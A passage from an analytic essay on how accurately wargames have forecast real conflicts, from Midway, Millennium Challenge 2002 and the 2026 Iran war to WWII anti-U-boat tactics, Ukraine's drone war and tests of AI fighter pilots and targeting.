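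Ugaki's ruling also looks better than its reputation. In the game, aircraft based on Midway made the attack. In the real battle, those aircraft hit no carriers, and dive-bombers from American carriers did the damage. Three hits was therefore a better forecast of that attack than nine, which Okumiya got from a single roll of the dice.

The more useful warning came when, by the airmen's account, somebody asked what the Japanese carriers would do if American ships appeared on their flank while their aircraft were away attacking Midway, and nobody had a good answer. Admiral Yamamoto, the fleet commander, told Vice Admiral Nagumo, who led the carriers, to keep half his aircraft armed for use against ships. But on the morning of the battle Nagumo abandoned this precaution under pressure and ordered those aircraft rearmed for a second attack on the island, shortly before a scout plane reported American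 ships.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

In the summer of 2002 the US military held Millennium Challenge, an exercise to test new ideas about fast, networked warfare in a Persian Gulf war set in 2007. It cost $250 million and took two years to plan, according to Just Security's *What A War Game Already Told Us About Iran* (2026). The U.S. Naval Institute put the number of participants at 13,500, most of them in headquarters across the United States and abroad, with computers simulating most of the forces. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded Red, an enemy that resembled Iran.

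Blue, the American side, sent Red an ultimatum that ended with a demand for unconditional surrender. Van Riper decided an attack was coming and struck first. He had moved small boats around the Gulf until the Americans saw their movements as routine, and he signalled the attack with a code word in the daily call to prayer. In Just Security's account, cruise missiles came from the shore, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft, while speedboats full of explosives charged the American ships. The attack overwhelmed the ships' Aegis air defence system and, in the simulation, sank an aircraft carrier, ten cruisers and five amphibious ships. In a real war, those losses would have killed about 20,000 people.

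The organisers refloated the fleet and went on. General Peter Pace, then the second-ranking US officer, defended the decision by arguing that stopping Blue on the first day would have wasted the other thirteen. That is a fair reason to continue an exercise of this size, and the organisers could do so while still accepting that the fleet had sunk. Van Riper had a stronger complaint about what came next. The organisers told him to switch on his anti-aircraft radars so that Blue could destroy them, forbade him to shoot down approaching aircraft, and made him reveal where his units were. He stepped down as Red's commander and wrote that the result was "preordained". After those orders, a Blue victory was little evidence that the new ideas would work against an enemy free to respond.

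Defenders of the exercise say that flaws in the simulation helped Van Riper win his opening battle. They say that the computer let small boats carry missiles too heavy for them, and that Red's motorcycle couriers delivered orders without the delay real couriers would have had. The missile objection would apply to only part of the attack if, as Just Security reports, the missiles came from larger launchers and the boats carried explosives. The courier objection applies more broadly. The U.S. Naval Institute also doubted that so many boats could have reached all the main ships at once. If only one ship had been attacked first, the others might have defended themselves.

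Just Security argues that Van Riper's report accurately predicted what Iran would do in 2026. Some of the report does match what happened. Iran's Revolutionary Guard, which controls most of the country's missiles and fast boats, had authorized its 31 provincial commands to launch without further orders, much as Van Riper's units could act alone. Red's government survived the exercise, and Iran's has survived so far.

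Van Riper's first strike and the sunken fleet in Millennium Challenge did not match the 2026 war. The United States and Israel attacked first, with another round of talks due on 2 March. By June, American ships had a near-perfect record of intercepting Iranian cruise missiles, drones and small boats, according to CIMSEC's *Iran War Series* (2026). Nor has the war matched a simulation published by 19FortyFive (2023), in which Iran fired more than 100 missiles and sank a carrier, with over 2,000 dead. By late August, 18 Americans had been killed in combat-related operations, according to Ynet's *Trump was warned an Iran war could spiral* (2026). The Navy had 24 years to improve its defences after Millennium Challenge, so its success doesn't show that Van Riper's attack would have failed in 2002. But the exercise forecast how Iran would organise itself much better than it forecast what Iran's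 weapons would do to warships.

### The strait closes

American and Israeli forces, which used AI to help choose targets, attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. On 4 March Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil had passed. Iran had threatened to do this for two decades, and in mid-February the Revolutionary Guard had held a live-fire exercise there called "Smart Control of the Strait of Hormuz".

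Former officials soon said they had foreseen it in their games. *War games and warnings on Strait of Hormuz went unheeded by Trump* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in the Philadelphia Inquirer, quotes Dennis Ross, a senior official in the Obama White House, as saying, "Every single time, the first thing we focused on was the strait." Goldenberg (2026), in *I Wargamed Iran for Obama*, recalls 15 years of games in which Iran, once it thought its survival was at stake, struck American bases, harassed shipping, called on allied militias and attacked oil installations. He called what followed the attack "entirely predictable".

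All of this testimony dates from after the strait closed, and most of the games remain secret, so it probably favours successes, as the published record of wargames generally does. Ross also said, "We assumed that if you go to war with Iran, this was their counterpoint." If the organisers wrote that assumption into the scenario, as in the British game of 1905, it was not the players' forecast. Ross's words don't show whether they did.

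Some evidence suggests that the warning reached the president in time. Days before the war, Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, told Donald Trump that Iran would probably move to close the strait and strike American forces and allies, according to people familiar with the meeting cited by the *Wall Street Journal* and reported by Ynet. Gabbard also warned that killing the supreme leader could bring a harder-line government to power, which happened.

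### What the players wrote down beforehand

Written accounts of three games date from before the war. Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst, ran two of them at the Brookings Institution and published reports on both. He also described the third, earlier game. In all three, Americans with experience of Iran played its leaders.

| Game | What set off the crisis | What the Iran team did |
|---|---|---|
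| About 2008 | American cruise missiles hit a Revolutionary Guard base | Fired missiles at American bases in Kuwait and Qatar |
| December 2009 | An Israeli strike destroyed the nuclear programme | Fired missiles at Israel and at Saudi oil installations, then began mining the strait |
| September 2012 | American cruise missiles hit a Revolutionary Guard base | Carried out small terrorist attacks, harassed ships in the strait and laid a few mines there |

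*A Series of Unfortunate Events* (Pollack, 2012) describes the last of these in detail. The crisis began with an Iranian bombing that killed 129 Americans at a hotel. The American team, made up mostly of former senior officials, responded with cyberattacks and several dozen cruise missiles at one isolated base, while assuring Iran that the United States did not want to overthrow its government. The Iran team thought it had to act in the strait, because Iran had often promised to and would look weak if it didn't. It meant its response to be restrained, but mines hit two ships in quick succession and the Americans concluded that Iran was trying to close the strait. The game ended as they began a large war.

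Two other records of this game date from the same month. The Day's *U.S.-Iran war game warns of many risks*, by a columnist who watched the game, describes how each side misread the other while choosing what it thought were restrained moves. Pollack discussed the result on American radio the following week, in an interview that Brookings reprinted as *Simulated War Between U.S.-Iran Has Grisly End*. These records show that the players came up with their Iranian response before the real one happened.

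But people now remember Iran's response in the game as bolder than it was. Sky News' *Ex-CIA analyst predicted Iran crisis years ago* (2026) describes Iran closing the strait. In Pollack's report, Iran laid "a relatively small number of mines" to threaten shipping, but the American team thought a closure was under way. Retelling may also have made General Milley's warning about Kyiv sound more definite than it was.

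As a conditional forecast, the 2012 game was right in 2026 but wrong in 2025. Its lesson was that Iran would feel bound to act in the strait after even a limited American attack on its soil. In June 2025 American aircraft bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar, as the team in the earliest game had done, but it left the strait alone. In *Iran Conflict and the Strait of Hormuz*, a report for the US Congress, Ratner, Brown and colleagues (2025) could not tell whether Iran had been unwilling or unable to disrupt shipping.

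Pollack now attributes the difference to the aim of the 2026 attack. "We were going for regime change," he told the *New York Times*, and he said that was why Iran closed the strait. This is plausible, and Goldenberg makes a similar distinction. But in the 2012 game, the Iran team laid its mines even after an explicit assurance that its government was safe. The officials who expected Iran to hold back in 2026 were relying on the most recent real case, which had contradicted the game. They mistakenly treated an attack that killed Iran's leader as the same kind of event as a raid on its nuclear sites.

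The 2009 game was wrong about 2025 in a similar way, since Iran did not attack Saudi oil or mine the strait after the Israeli strikes that June. According to *Osiraq Redux* (Pollack, 2010), the organisers and some of the Iran players thought at the time that the team had gone much further than the real government would. Their doubt was sound for an Israeli attack, but when America went to war against the regime in 2026, Iran's leaders went further than the team had.

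These games were more consistent about how the Americans would behave. In the games of about 2008 and 2012, the American teams thought they had done the minimum that voters would accept, assumed that Iran's threats were only talk, and were surprised when the Iran team carried them out. In June 2025 Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said that closing the strait would be "economic suicide" for Iran. The games' forecast of American behavior may deserve more trust than their forecasts about Iran, because former American officials were playing people much like themselves. Pollack argued that Americans playing Iranians probably read American signals better than real Iranians would.

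### The wrong weapon

Rubio's reasoning assumed that Iran would block the strait with dozens or hundreds of mines, as most analysts had long expected. Mines would threaten every tanker, so closing the strait this way would have stopped Iran's own oil exports too. On that assumption, it made sense to think that Iran would close the strait only as a last resort.

Iran used shore-based missiles and cheap drones instead, which let it choose its targets. By 12 March its attacks had cut the flow of oil to a trickle, while the Americans were still worrying that it might lay mines, according to Michigan Public (2026). Ships carrying Iranian oil kept sailing until the United States imposed its own blockade in April. Ewers and Tabatabai (2026), in *How the Iran War Confirmed, Contradicted, and Complicated U.S. Policy*, add that Iran let selected ships through and charged some of them tolls in Chinese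 currency.

The planners' mistake about weapons thus led some of them to forecast a decision wrongly. Players can choose only moves that the rules allow and that they know about, just as Green's students could choose only from their lists. In June 2025 senators asked Admiral Brad Cooper, who was about to take over American forces in the Middle East, about the threat to the strait. He talked about mine warfare and did not mention drones, although Russia and Ukraine had been firing them at each other for years.

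The planners have a partial defence. The White House says that American forces destroyed more than 40 minelaying vessels, so Iran may have laid few mines because the Americans had prepared for many. Iran's restraint also did not last. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, it laid mines in the months after the war began and repeatedly closed the strait to all traffic. The American blockade may have contributed, because once Iran's own tankers could not leave, mining the strait did Iran much less harm.

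The number of mines is hard to establish. On 30 October, Altman (2026) reported in *Iran Used Limpet Mine Placed On Ship's Hull* that an attacker had fixed a mine directly to a ship. In November the Revolutionary Guard was claiming almost daily that ships had struck mines, but Stickings and Watkins (2026), in *Iran exaggerates Hormuz sea mine threat but uses fear to tighten grip*, found naval experts who doubted these claims. The forecast of heavy mining would have looked clearly wrong in March and unresolved in December. The few mines and small boats used by the 2012 Iran team were closer to what happened in the early weeks than the planners' massive minefield was. The team had no cheap long-range attack drones, which Iran did not yet have in large numbers.

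Experts also wrongly expected Iran's allied militias to do much of the damage, according to Ewers and Tabatabai, who study Iran at American research institutes. Israel had already crippled Hamas and badly weakened Hezbollah in Lebanon, the Iraqi groups did less than expected, and the Houthis in Yemen did not fire until a month into the war. The Houthis have since become much more active, and by late November they were repeatedly attacking Saudi oil and transport facilities, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). In the 2009 game, Hezbollah fired about 100 short-range rockets a day into northern Israel. That may have been reasonable for 2009, but assumptions about an ally's strength can quickly go out of date.

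Experts, however, underestimated how widely Iran would attack its neighbours. They expected it to strike American troops in countries such as Bahrain and Saudi Arabia and to spare those it saw as uninvolved, above all Oman. On the first day it launched missiles or drones at all six Arab states of the Gulf, and it hit civilian targets as well as bases. Goldenberg says the expectation of attacks on Gulf oil and bases was "common wisdom" among American experts, whereas Ewers and Tabatabai accept Trump's statement that nobody expected their speed and intensity. Both can be right, because the written games include attacks on Kuwait, Qatar and Saudi Arabia, but no single game includes attacks on all three.

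None of the written games lasted long enough to forecast how the closure would end. The 2009 game covered eight days, and the 2012 game stopped with the first large American strikes. Officials gave estimates instead. Cooper told the senators that reopening the strait could take "weeks and months". Ratner and colleagues wrote of days, weeks or perhaps months, particularly if there were many mines to clear. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Iran could keep the strait closed for one to six months, according to a March CNN report cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A Pentagon spokesman called a six-month closure "an impossibility".

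The Strait of Hormuz was still shut on 26 August, nearly six months into the war (Fortune, *Six months into the Iran war, Hormuz is still shut*, 2026). Some ships had got through during an April ceasefire, but a June agreement to end the war had collapsed within weeks (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Conflict with Iran*, 2026). On 3 December, nine months after the closure began, Iran claimed that another tanker had hit a mine, and the American blockade had turned back 163 ships (CBS News, *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*). Even the top of the intelligence agency's range was therefore probably too low.

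The estimates were too short partly because American strikes destroyed less than planners had hoped. In his 2010 report, Pollack thought the American side would probably have destroyed all of Iran's forces around the strait in another move or two. In the real war, after weeks of bombing, Iran still had about 40 percent of its attack drones and more than 60 percent of its missile launchers, according to American estimates in Asharq Al-Awsat's *For Iran, Flexing Control Over Hormuz Is a New Deterrent*. The players of the first Ukraine game made the same mistake about mobile air defences. Pollack now thinks reopening the strait by force would take at least one Army division on the Iranian coast, searching "almost door to door".

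## Correcting forecasts while a war is being fought: U-boats and drones

The assumptions in a peacetime wargame come from tests, old wars and guesswork, and most such games are played only once. When fighting starts, a staff has a motive to repeat them, and it can compare the assumptions with reports from the front and change the rules before playing again.

### The loop

The correction works in four steps:

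1. The staff collects reports of recent battles and replays them, changing the rules until the game produces what the reports describe.
2. Players try different tactics under the new rules and look for one that does better.
3. The staff teaches that tactic to the units that will use it.
4. New reports show whether the tactic worked, and the staff starts again.

Planners thus replace one long forecast with many short ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that enemy countermeasures reduce a weapon's hit rate by 10 percent every month. A planner who relies on a year-old figure will be wrong by a factor of 3.5, while one who updates it every two months will never be wrong by more than a factor of about 1.2. If the hit rate falls by 40 percent a month, even the planner who updates every two months can be wrong by a factor of 2.8, so updating helps only if it happens faster than the weapon's performance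 changes.

How well a staff corrects its forecasts also depends on what it is willing to change. Sloan (2019), in *The Royal Navy and Organizational Learning*, borrows a distinction from the management theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schon between correcting errors within a set of rules and questioning the rules themselves. A thermostat, for example, corrects the temperature but does not check whether the setting is right. A staff that only adjusts hit rates will likewise keep making mistakes if the enemy is fighting in a way the rules do not allow for.

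### Reconstructing the U-boat

The Royal Navy used this process against German submarines. In January 1942 it set up the Western Approaches Tactical Unit (WATU) at its Liverpool headquarters under Captain Gilbert Roberts. Roberts was a gunnery officer who had taught with wargames before the war and had left the navy in 1938 because of ill health. Most of his staff came from the Women's Royal Naval Service.

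Roberts asked captains back from sea what they did when a U-boat torpedoed a ship in their convoy at night. They talked of going to action stations and increasing speed, which he thought amounted to nothing. His team replayed recent attacks on the floor and used the escorts' reports to work out where the U-boat could have been. Sloan gives the reasoning:

1. Escort captains believed that U-boats fired from outside the ring of escorts, which lay up to 5,000 yards from the convoy.
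2. Roberts credited German torpedoes with a range of 5,400 yards. He assumed that a U-boat captain who wanted to be sure of a hit would fire from half that distance, or 2,700 yards.
3. A U-boat that close to its target would be inside the ring.
4. The safest way in was from behind, so the escorts should look for the attacker among the merchant ships or astern of them.

The resulting tactic was Raspberry. On one code word, the escorts began a coordinated sonar search without waiting for detailed orders in the dark. *The Wargame That Revealed a Nazi U-Boat Tactic* (Parkin, 2020) tells the popular version, in which the floor game revealed how U-boats attacked.

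The evidence for that version is weak. In *Western Approaches Tactical Unit*, Carlson (2025) traces both of the main books on the unit to memoirs that Roberts wrote more than twenty years after the war, when he was ill and his memory was failing. Carlson compared them with wartime documents and found that Raspberry was largely a modified version of Buttercup, a manoeuvre devised by Frederic Walker, the navy's best-known U-boat hunter. In Buttercup the escorts turned outward and lit up the sea with flares, while in Raspberry they turned inward, covered the whole perimeter and used sonar first. In his memoirs, Roberts seems to have confused Raspberry with a later daytime tactic. Sloan repeats a story that Admiral Noble, who commanded the Western Approaches, told Churchill a corrected tactic would reach the fleet within 24 hours. By Carlson's dates, however, Roberts presented Raspberry in early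 April 1942 and escorts apparently first used it in May, so the first round took three to four months.

Carlson also thinks the reconstruction was wrong, because German records and captains' biographies contradict Roberts about the type of torpedo, the firing position and what the U-boat did next. But the reconstruction seems closer to how the best German captains fought. *The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack* (Lloyd, MacKay and Price, 2025) describes how these "aces" slipped through the escorts and fired from inside the convoy, as Otto Kretschmer did against SC 7 in 1940. They preferred a short-range electric torpedo, but German boats also carried a steam torpedo that ran much farther and could be fired from outside the escorts. The British captured Kretschmer in March 1941, and novices who lacked the skill to attack from inside the convoy were replacing captains like him. Roberts's team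 had probably worked out how the most successful U-boats of 1940 fought, but the fleet did not receive its findings until 1942.

Replaying battles from one side's reports makes this kind of error likely. Escort captains could report where and when a ship had been hit, but not where the U-boat had been, so the team estimated its position using an assumption about half the torpedo's range.

Roberts also adjudicated the games himself. In a famous session, Admiral Max Horton, Noble's successor and a former submarine captain, played the U-boat and lost five times in a row to a young Wren, Janet Okell. Carlson concludes that Roberts skewed the results, and notes that the account in Horton's biography is different.

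### What changed at sea

Sloan uses convoy SC 104 to illustrate the new tactics. On the night of 13 October 1942, U-boats torpedoed six of its ships in a little over four hours. The escorts then carried out Raspberry, and the destroyer *Fame* detected a U-boat four miles behind the convoy, roughly where escorts should look according to the reconstruction. The boat surfaced after a depth-charge attack and escaped in rough weather. *Fame* sank another U-boat on 16 October, but found it in daylight about two miles ahead of the convoy, so that sinking can hardly be credited to Raspberry.

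Monthly shipping losses don't clearly show Raspberry's effect either. Sloan cites a fall from 120 merchant ships sunk in October 1942 to 76 in December and 31 the following October, but leaves out March 1943. According to the British official history quoted by Lloyd and colleagues, U-boats sank more than half a million tons of shipping in 20 days that month, and nearly two-thirds of the ships sunk were in convoy. The fleet had by then been using Raspberry for about ten months.

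In May 1943 the Allies sank 42 U-boats, and Germany temporarily withdrew the rest from the North Atlantic. *Numbers are Essential* attributes this to Allied reinforcements. Between late March and early May the Allies stopped the Arctic convoys to Russia, moved the escorts to the Atlantic and formed six new support groups to help convoys under attack. Two more squadrons of very-long-range aircraft joined the only one already there. Also in May, the navy replaced Raspberry with Banana, which went back to searching by eye first, as Walker had done.

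The reinforcement explains the timing far better than the tactic does, but WATU had helped plan how to use the reinforcement. Curry notes that besides replaying attacks and teaching, the unit ran a map game to find out whether support groups could reach convoys under attack in time. The game indicated that they could, and they did. This is a better test of the unit's forecasting than Raspberry, because it depended on distances and speeds, which the staff knew, rather than on the private habits of German captains.

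Training was probably the unit's largest contribution. Most escort commanders were reservists with no training in anti-submarine warfare, and about 5,000 officers took its one-week course between 1942 and 1945. Patrick Blackett, the navy's chief operational scientist, calculated that some 60 percent of shipping losses might have been at least partly avoidable if the weaker escort groups had matched the better ones. This suggests that teaching every group a mediocre tactic could save more ships than having Walker alone use an excellent one. The calculation does not show how much of the gap the course closed.

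The German acoustic torpedo led to a much faster round of correction. It homed on the noise of a ship's propellers, and U-boats first used it against convoys on 19 to 24 September 1943. By 27 September Horton's headquarters had sent out a first draft of a counter-tactic called Step Aside. Roberts later claimed it for WATU, but Carlson credits civilian engineers. They believed the torpedo listened through a single beam pointing forward, so they had escorts turn away from its likely path and then slow to 7 or 8 knots. The torpedo had two beams, and the turn might have taken a ship into one of them. Slowing down still helped, because the torpedo could follow only ships moving at 10 to 18 knots. Even so, the torpedoes hit nearly two dozen escorts by the end of the war.

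British scientists also tried to forecast what the Germans would do next. Two wartime studies warned that U-boats could stay outside the escorts and fire salvos of long-range torpedoes into the whole mass of a large convoy. Lloyd and colleagues found in a computer simulation that this tactic would have sunk many more ships, though the figures are uncertain because they calibrated the model on only two convoys. The British had correctly identified a more effective tactic, but the Germans never adopted it. Lloyd and colleagues blame a lack of German operational research, Admiral Dönitz's style of command and a culture that rewarded individual aces.

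### Eight games before the 2023 offensive

In the first months of 2023, American, British and Ukrainian officers held eight tabletop games to plan a Ukrainian offensive in the south. They concluded that if everything went to plan, Ukraine could reach the Sea of Azov in 60 to 90 days and cut Russia's land route to Crimea, according to Euromaidan Press' *Why Ukraine's counteroffensive failed*. The attack began on 7 June. The Washington Post's *In Ukraine, a war of incremental gains as counteroffensive stalls* reports the outcomes of nearly six months of fighting.

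| | Forecast or goal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the village of Robotyne, nearly nine miles away | First 24 hours | Ukraine claimed it on 28 August, after 82 days |
| Reach the Sea of Azov, some 60 miles away | 60 to 90 days | Not reached; about 12 miles gained |
| Land retaken | | About 200 square miles |

The forecast implied an advance of 1.1 to 1.6 kilometres a day. CSIS's *Seizing the Initiative in Ukraine* measured about 90 metres a day around Robotyne from early June to late August, so the forecast was 12 to 18 times too fast. A planner without a wargame could have used the 590 metres a day that Ukraine averaged against prepared defences near Kherson in 2022. That would have been 6.6 times too fast, but closer than the games. The comparison is a little unfair to the games, since 60 to 90 days was their best case.

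Mines did the most damage at the start. The commander of the 47th Brigade, which led the attack, found a Russian map showing more than 20,000 mines in an area about four miles wide and four miles deep, or roughly three mines for every metre of front. The Ukrainians had scouted the ground, but drone cameras could not see buried mines. Russia had also deepened its minefields from 120 metres to 500 in some places. A standard American rocket-fired charge clears a lane about 100 metres long, so the shallower field takes two charges and the deeper one five. If each charge has an 80 percent chance (an invented figure) of working before the Russians hit the vehicle that fires it, the chance of getting through falls from 64 percent to 33. In the first days, Ukraine lost about 60 percent of its mine-clearing equipment to damage or destruction.

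On the fourth day General Zaluzhny, the Ukrainian commander, stopped the massed armoured attacks. Infantry then advanced in groups of about ten, which saved vehicles but was much slower. Small attack drones became the main danger. "At first, our problem was mines. Now, it's FPV drones," a platoon commander told the Post. The pilot of an FPV (first-person view) drone wears a headset that shows the picture from the drone's camera and flies it into the target.

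Halstead quotes a senior Ukrainian official who dismissed the games afterwards because "it doesn't work like that now". Wargamers replied that Ukraine had not carried out the plan they had tested. The Americans had wanted Ukraine to start in mid-April, concentrate its attack on one axis and have well-drilled troops use tanks, infantry and artillery together. Ukraine attacked in June, on three axes, with new brigades.

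The American reply is stronger on timing than on concentration. The delay gave Russia more time to dig and lay mines. But CSIS argues that Russia expected an attack in the south and had fortified that sector most heavily, so a larger Ukrainian force there would have met a larger Russian one. Ukraine's attacks in the east also tied down Russian troops. The Americans could still be right that one heavier attack would have gone farther, because nobody tried it.

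The lack of training was visible long before the attack. About 70 percent of the 47th Brigade had no combat experience, and when General Milley visited its soldiers in Germany in January, many told him they had only recently been civilians. A forecast that depends on skilled troops is of little use when commanders can see that their troops will lack those skills.

The forecast of 60 to 90 days cannot be scored as a plain miss, because its conditions were not met. That does not excuse the 24-hour goal, which the brigade missed by 81 days. The brigade set out with that goal in June, after the delay and the choice of three axes were known. Planners had apparently not lowered their expectations to fit the plan Ukraine was going to use.

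They also drew little on the current fighting in the preparations. Ukrainian soldiers brought their own drones to the training in Germany, but instructors at first refused to include them because the programme was already fixed. They added drones after the Ukrainians complained. Roberts, by contrast, spoke to captains as their ships came in, though his reconstruction may have been out of date.

### From Karabakh to the fibre-optic cable

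Forecasts about drones have gone out of date even faster. In autumn 2020 Azerbaijan defeated Armenia in a six-week war over Nagorno-Karabakh. Few experts had predicted such a clear victory, according to ECFR's *Military lessons from Nagorno-Karabakh* (2020). Azerbaijan's best-known weapons were the Turkish TB2, a reusable drone that fires small guided missiles, and the Israeli Harop, which circles over an area and then dives onto its target. European Security & Defence (2021) called it the first modern war decided mainly by unmanned weapons, but found Azerbaijan's victory unsurprising given the balance of forces. Military Strategy Magazine quotes a *Forbes* article that called the TB2 a "silver bullet" and mentioned suggestions that the tank was obsolete.

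A more careful analysis in The Moscow Times (2020) predicted that drones would spread faster than the defences designed to stop them, but that the defences would eventually catch up. It also noted that the air defences in Karabakh had included dated Soviet systems. The forecast is hard to score because it gave no year, but it got the order of events right.

Ukraine's TB2 drones had early successes against Russian columns in 2022, then Russian air defences improved. EVN Report, an Armenian magazine, counted no more than 100 Russian targets destroyed by TB2s, under 2 percent of more than 5,200 documented equipment losses. Ukraine had apparently lost 30 to 40 of the drones, or about one for every three targets destroyed.

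These figures also allow a check on the second Ukraine wargame of 2022, which forecast that fifty armed drones would destroy 150 vehicles a month. Russia's documented losses passed 5,200 that summer, about four months into the forecast period. At that rate, the drones would have destroyed about 600 vehicles by then, at least six times the TB2's documented total. Photographs miss some kills, so the true error is probably smaller.

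EVN Report also found that simple multicopters dropping mortar bombs or grenades had hit at least as many targets as the TB2. Small drones soon became dominant. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022, and more than 500 companies made 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025. Just Security puts the 2025 figure at about 3 million, at $300 to $400 each. Even the lower figure is about 600 times the 2022 output. A 2021 forecast that drones would dominate the next war would have been right in general but wrong about the drones' type, number, price and use.

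Russian units then jammed the radio frequencies that pilots usually used to control their drones. Ukrainian drones began to hop between frequencies, and Russia answered with jammers that covered a wider band. Both sides turned to drones that unroll a thin fibre-optic cable behind them for several kilometres. These drones have no radio signal to jam, so defenders have to shoot them down, hit them with other drones or find their crews. A hit rate measured before the jammers arrived would therefore have been far too high once jamming began, and a rate measured during jamming could be far too low after the change to cable.

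A weapon's design can change while its name stays the same. Russia's Geran began as a copy of Iran's Shahed, a long-range drone that dives onto its target. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* describes how Russian factories have repeatedly reworked its parts over four years of fighting, sometimes turning improvised fixes into standard equipment. A kill probability against the Geran is therefore meaningful only if it is dated.

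### How long a drone figure lasts

The Strategist, the commentary site of an Australian defence institute, estimates how long new battlefield technology stayed in service in Ukraine before something replaced it. The last column of the table shows the share that would still be in use after five months, about the time between the first wargames of 2023 and the offensive. It assumes that replacements come at random at a steady rate, which gives a share of e^(−5/L), where L is the average service life in months.

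| Period | Service life | Still in use after five months |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 7 months | 49% |
| 2023 | 5 to 6 months | 40% |
| 2024 | 3 to 4 months | 24% |
| Early 2025 | 4 to 6 weeks | 1% |

Other estimates are less extreme. The drone specialist Samuel Bendett put the cycle of new drones and new defences at two weeks to three months, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. The war correspondent David Kirichenko thought it typically took a few months and sometimes a few weeks. Service life is also only a proxy for how long a hit rate holds, because a new radio may change a drone's hit rate a great deal or hardly at all. As a reasonable working rule, a hit rate for a particular drone against a particular defence stays usable for one to three months. WATU's first round took three to four months, which would be too slow, but drafting Step Aside took a week, which would be fast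 enough.

Figures for quantities also go out of date, though more slowly. The Ukrainian army used about 10,000 drones a month in 2024 and more than 200,000 a month in 2025, so a model that kept the 2024 figure for a year would have been too low by a factor of 20. An advantage over the enemy can disappear quickly. Russia copied Ukraine's separate drone forces within months, according to razomua.media's *Why Ukraine's Advantage in Long-Range Drones Is Melting Away*, which describes the two sides as roughly even within 50 kilometres of the front. Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defence minister, writes in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2026) that the war is now defined less by territory than by this technological competition.

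The exercise Hedgehog, held in Estonia in May 2025, suggested that some findings last longer. More than 16,000 troops from 12 NATO countries took part. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report in February 2026, a team of about ten Ukrainians playing the enemy "destroyed" 17 armoured vehicles and made some 30 other mock strikes in half a day. An Estonian who helped to lead the opposing force said it had put two battalions out of action in a day.

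The count of 17 vehicles was an umpire's ruling, as in the tank exercises of the 1930s. If only one strike in three would have worked against real jamming and gunfire (a rate made up for illustration), the total drops to about six. The exercise was better evidence about how easily each side could spot the other. The attacking troops had pitched tents and parked vehicles with little attempt to hide them, and the drones found them. Ukrainian crews had learned by the summer of 2023 that vehicles in the open near the front get spotted, and this was still true two years and several generations of drones later.

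## Forecasting what AI will do in combat

Armed forces use AI to find targets and propose strikes, and they are testing it as a fighter pilot. The Iran war of 2026 provided data on two of the five estimates behind a forecast. Staffs chose and struck targets much faster with AI, as exercises had suggested they would, but the war did not end when officials expected. The figures for Iranian losses are in dispute. There is little evidence yet of how an enemy adapts to AI, and none of what an AI would choose if it directed a war, because people made the major decisions on both sides. Forecasters have only simulations and tests for AI pilots and large swarms.

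### From the simulator to a real fighter

In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ended its AlphaDogfight trials with a simulated dogfight between an AI program and an F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger. Heron Systems, a small contractor, had built the program, which reached the final with 213 kills and 16 deaths against other companies' programs, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Banger, who flew with a virtual-reality headset and a joystick, lost all five rounds and never fired a shot.

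If the program and the human pilot had been equally good, the program would have won all five rounds only one time in 32. But five rounds is a small sample. A program that wins just 55 percent of its fights will win five in a row about one time in 20. DARPA also tested only one human pilot.

The conditions also favoured the program. The Next Web (2020) pointed out that a machine in a simulation has perfect information, which no aircraft has in a real fight. The program's main strength was aiming its gun more accurately than Banger did, and accurate aim depends on knowing exactly where the enemy is. The program also often fired head-on at close range, an attack that safety rules forbid pilots to practise. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who ran the work at DARPA, told Fortune (2020) that pilots "never trust anything that's in simulation and modeling alone."

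DARPA and the Air Force then put AI pilots into the X-62A, an F-16 modified to fly under experimental software. Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* reports that the team went from installing the programs to the first dogfights against a human pilot in less than a year. In that time it changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. Some of those changes probably added new functions, so the number is only a rough measure of the work needed to move from the simulator to the aircraft. DARPA did not disclose who won, so nobody outside the programme can compare the flights with the 5–0 result.

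The newest tests, which ended in April 2026, removed another of the simulator's advantages. In earlier flights a human operator locked on to the target while the AI flew, but this time the AI also locked on, using an infrared sensor. It intercepted a T-38 trainer 27 times in eight flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*.

| | Simulator, 2020 | Earlier X-62A flights | X-62A flights, 2026 |
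|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the enemy | The simulator supplied exact positions | A human locked on | The AI locked on with an infrared sensor |
| Aircraft | Simulated F-16 | Real F-16 | Real F-16 |
| Opponent | One pilot with a headset and joystick | Crewed fighters | Crewed T-38 trainer |
| Shooting | Simulated gun | Simulated | Not in the published results |

The AI's flying skill carried over to a real aircraft. If the 27 intercepts were all that the AI attempted, its success rate against this target is probably about 90 percent or better, since a program with a 90 percent rate would succeed 27 times in a row only one time in 17. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) calls the flights a landmark, and they were the first in which the AI worked from live sensor data. But the target was an easy one, a trainer that could not shoot back, and a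 kill also requires a missile to hit. With the Sparrow missile's 51 percent hit rate in the Gulf War, a 90 percent intercept rate would give a kill probability of 46 percent.

No published flight results show the overwhelming gunnery that AI achieved in simulation in 2020. Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force's X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin's Tactical AI* (2026) reported in February that Lockheed had also flown AI missile-evasion manoeuvres on the X-62A, but flying a manoeuvre does not measure how often an aircraft would escape. Engineers are now adding a radar to the X-62A, and more elaborate tests should begin in early 2027. These will include teamwork with other airborne AI programs, according to Air Force Test Center's *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program*. Each upgrade lets testers measure something they previously had to assume, but only in a war would they face an enemy trying to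 fool the sensor.

### A thousand targets in a day

AI for targeting has gone further, because the United States has used it in a large war. Palantir, a data company, builds the Maven Smart System for the Pentagon. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains the steps of a strike:

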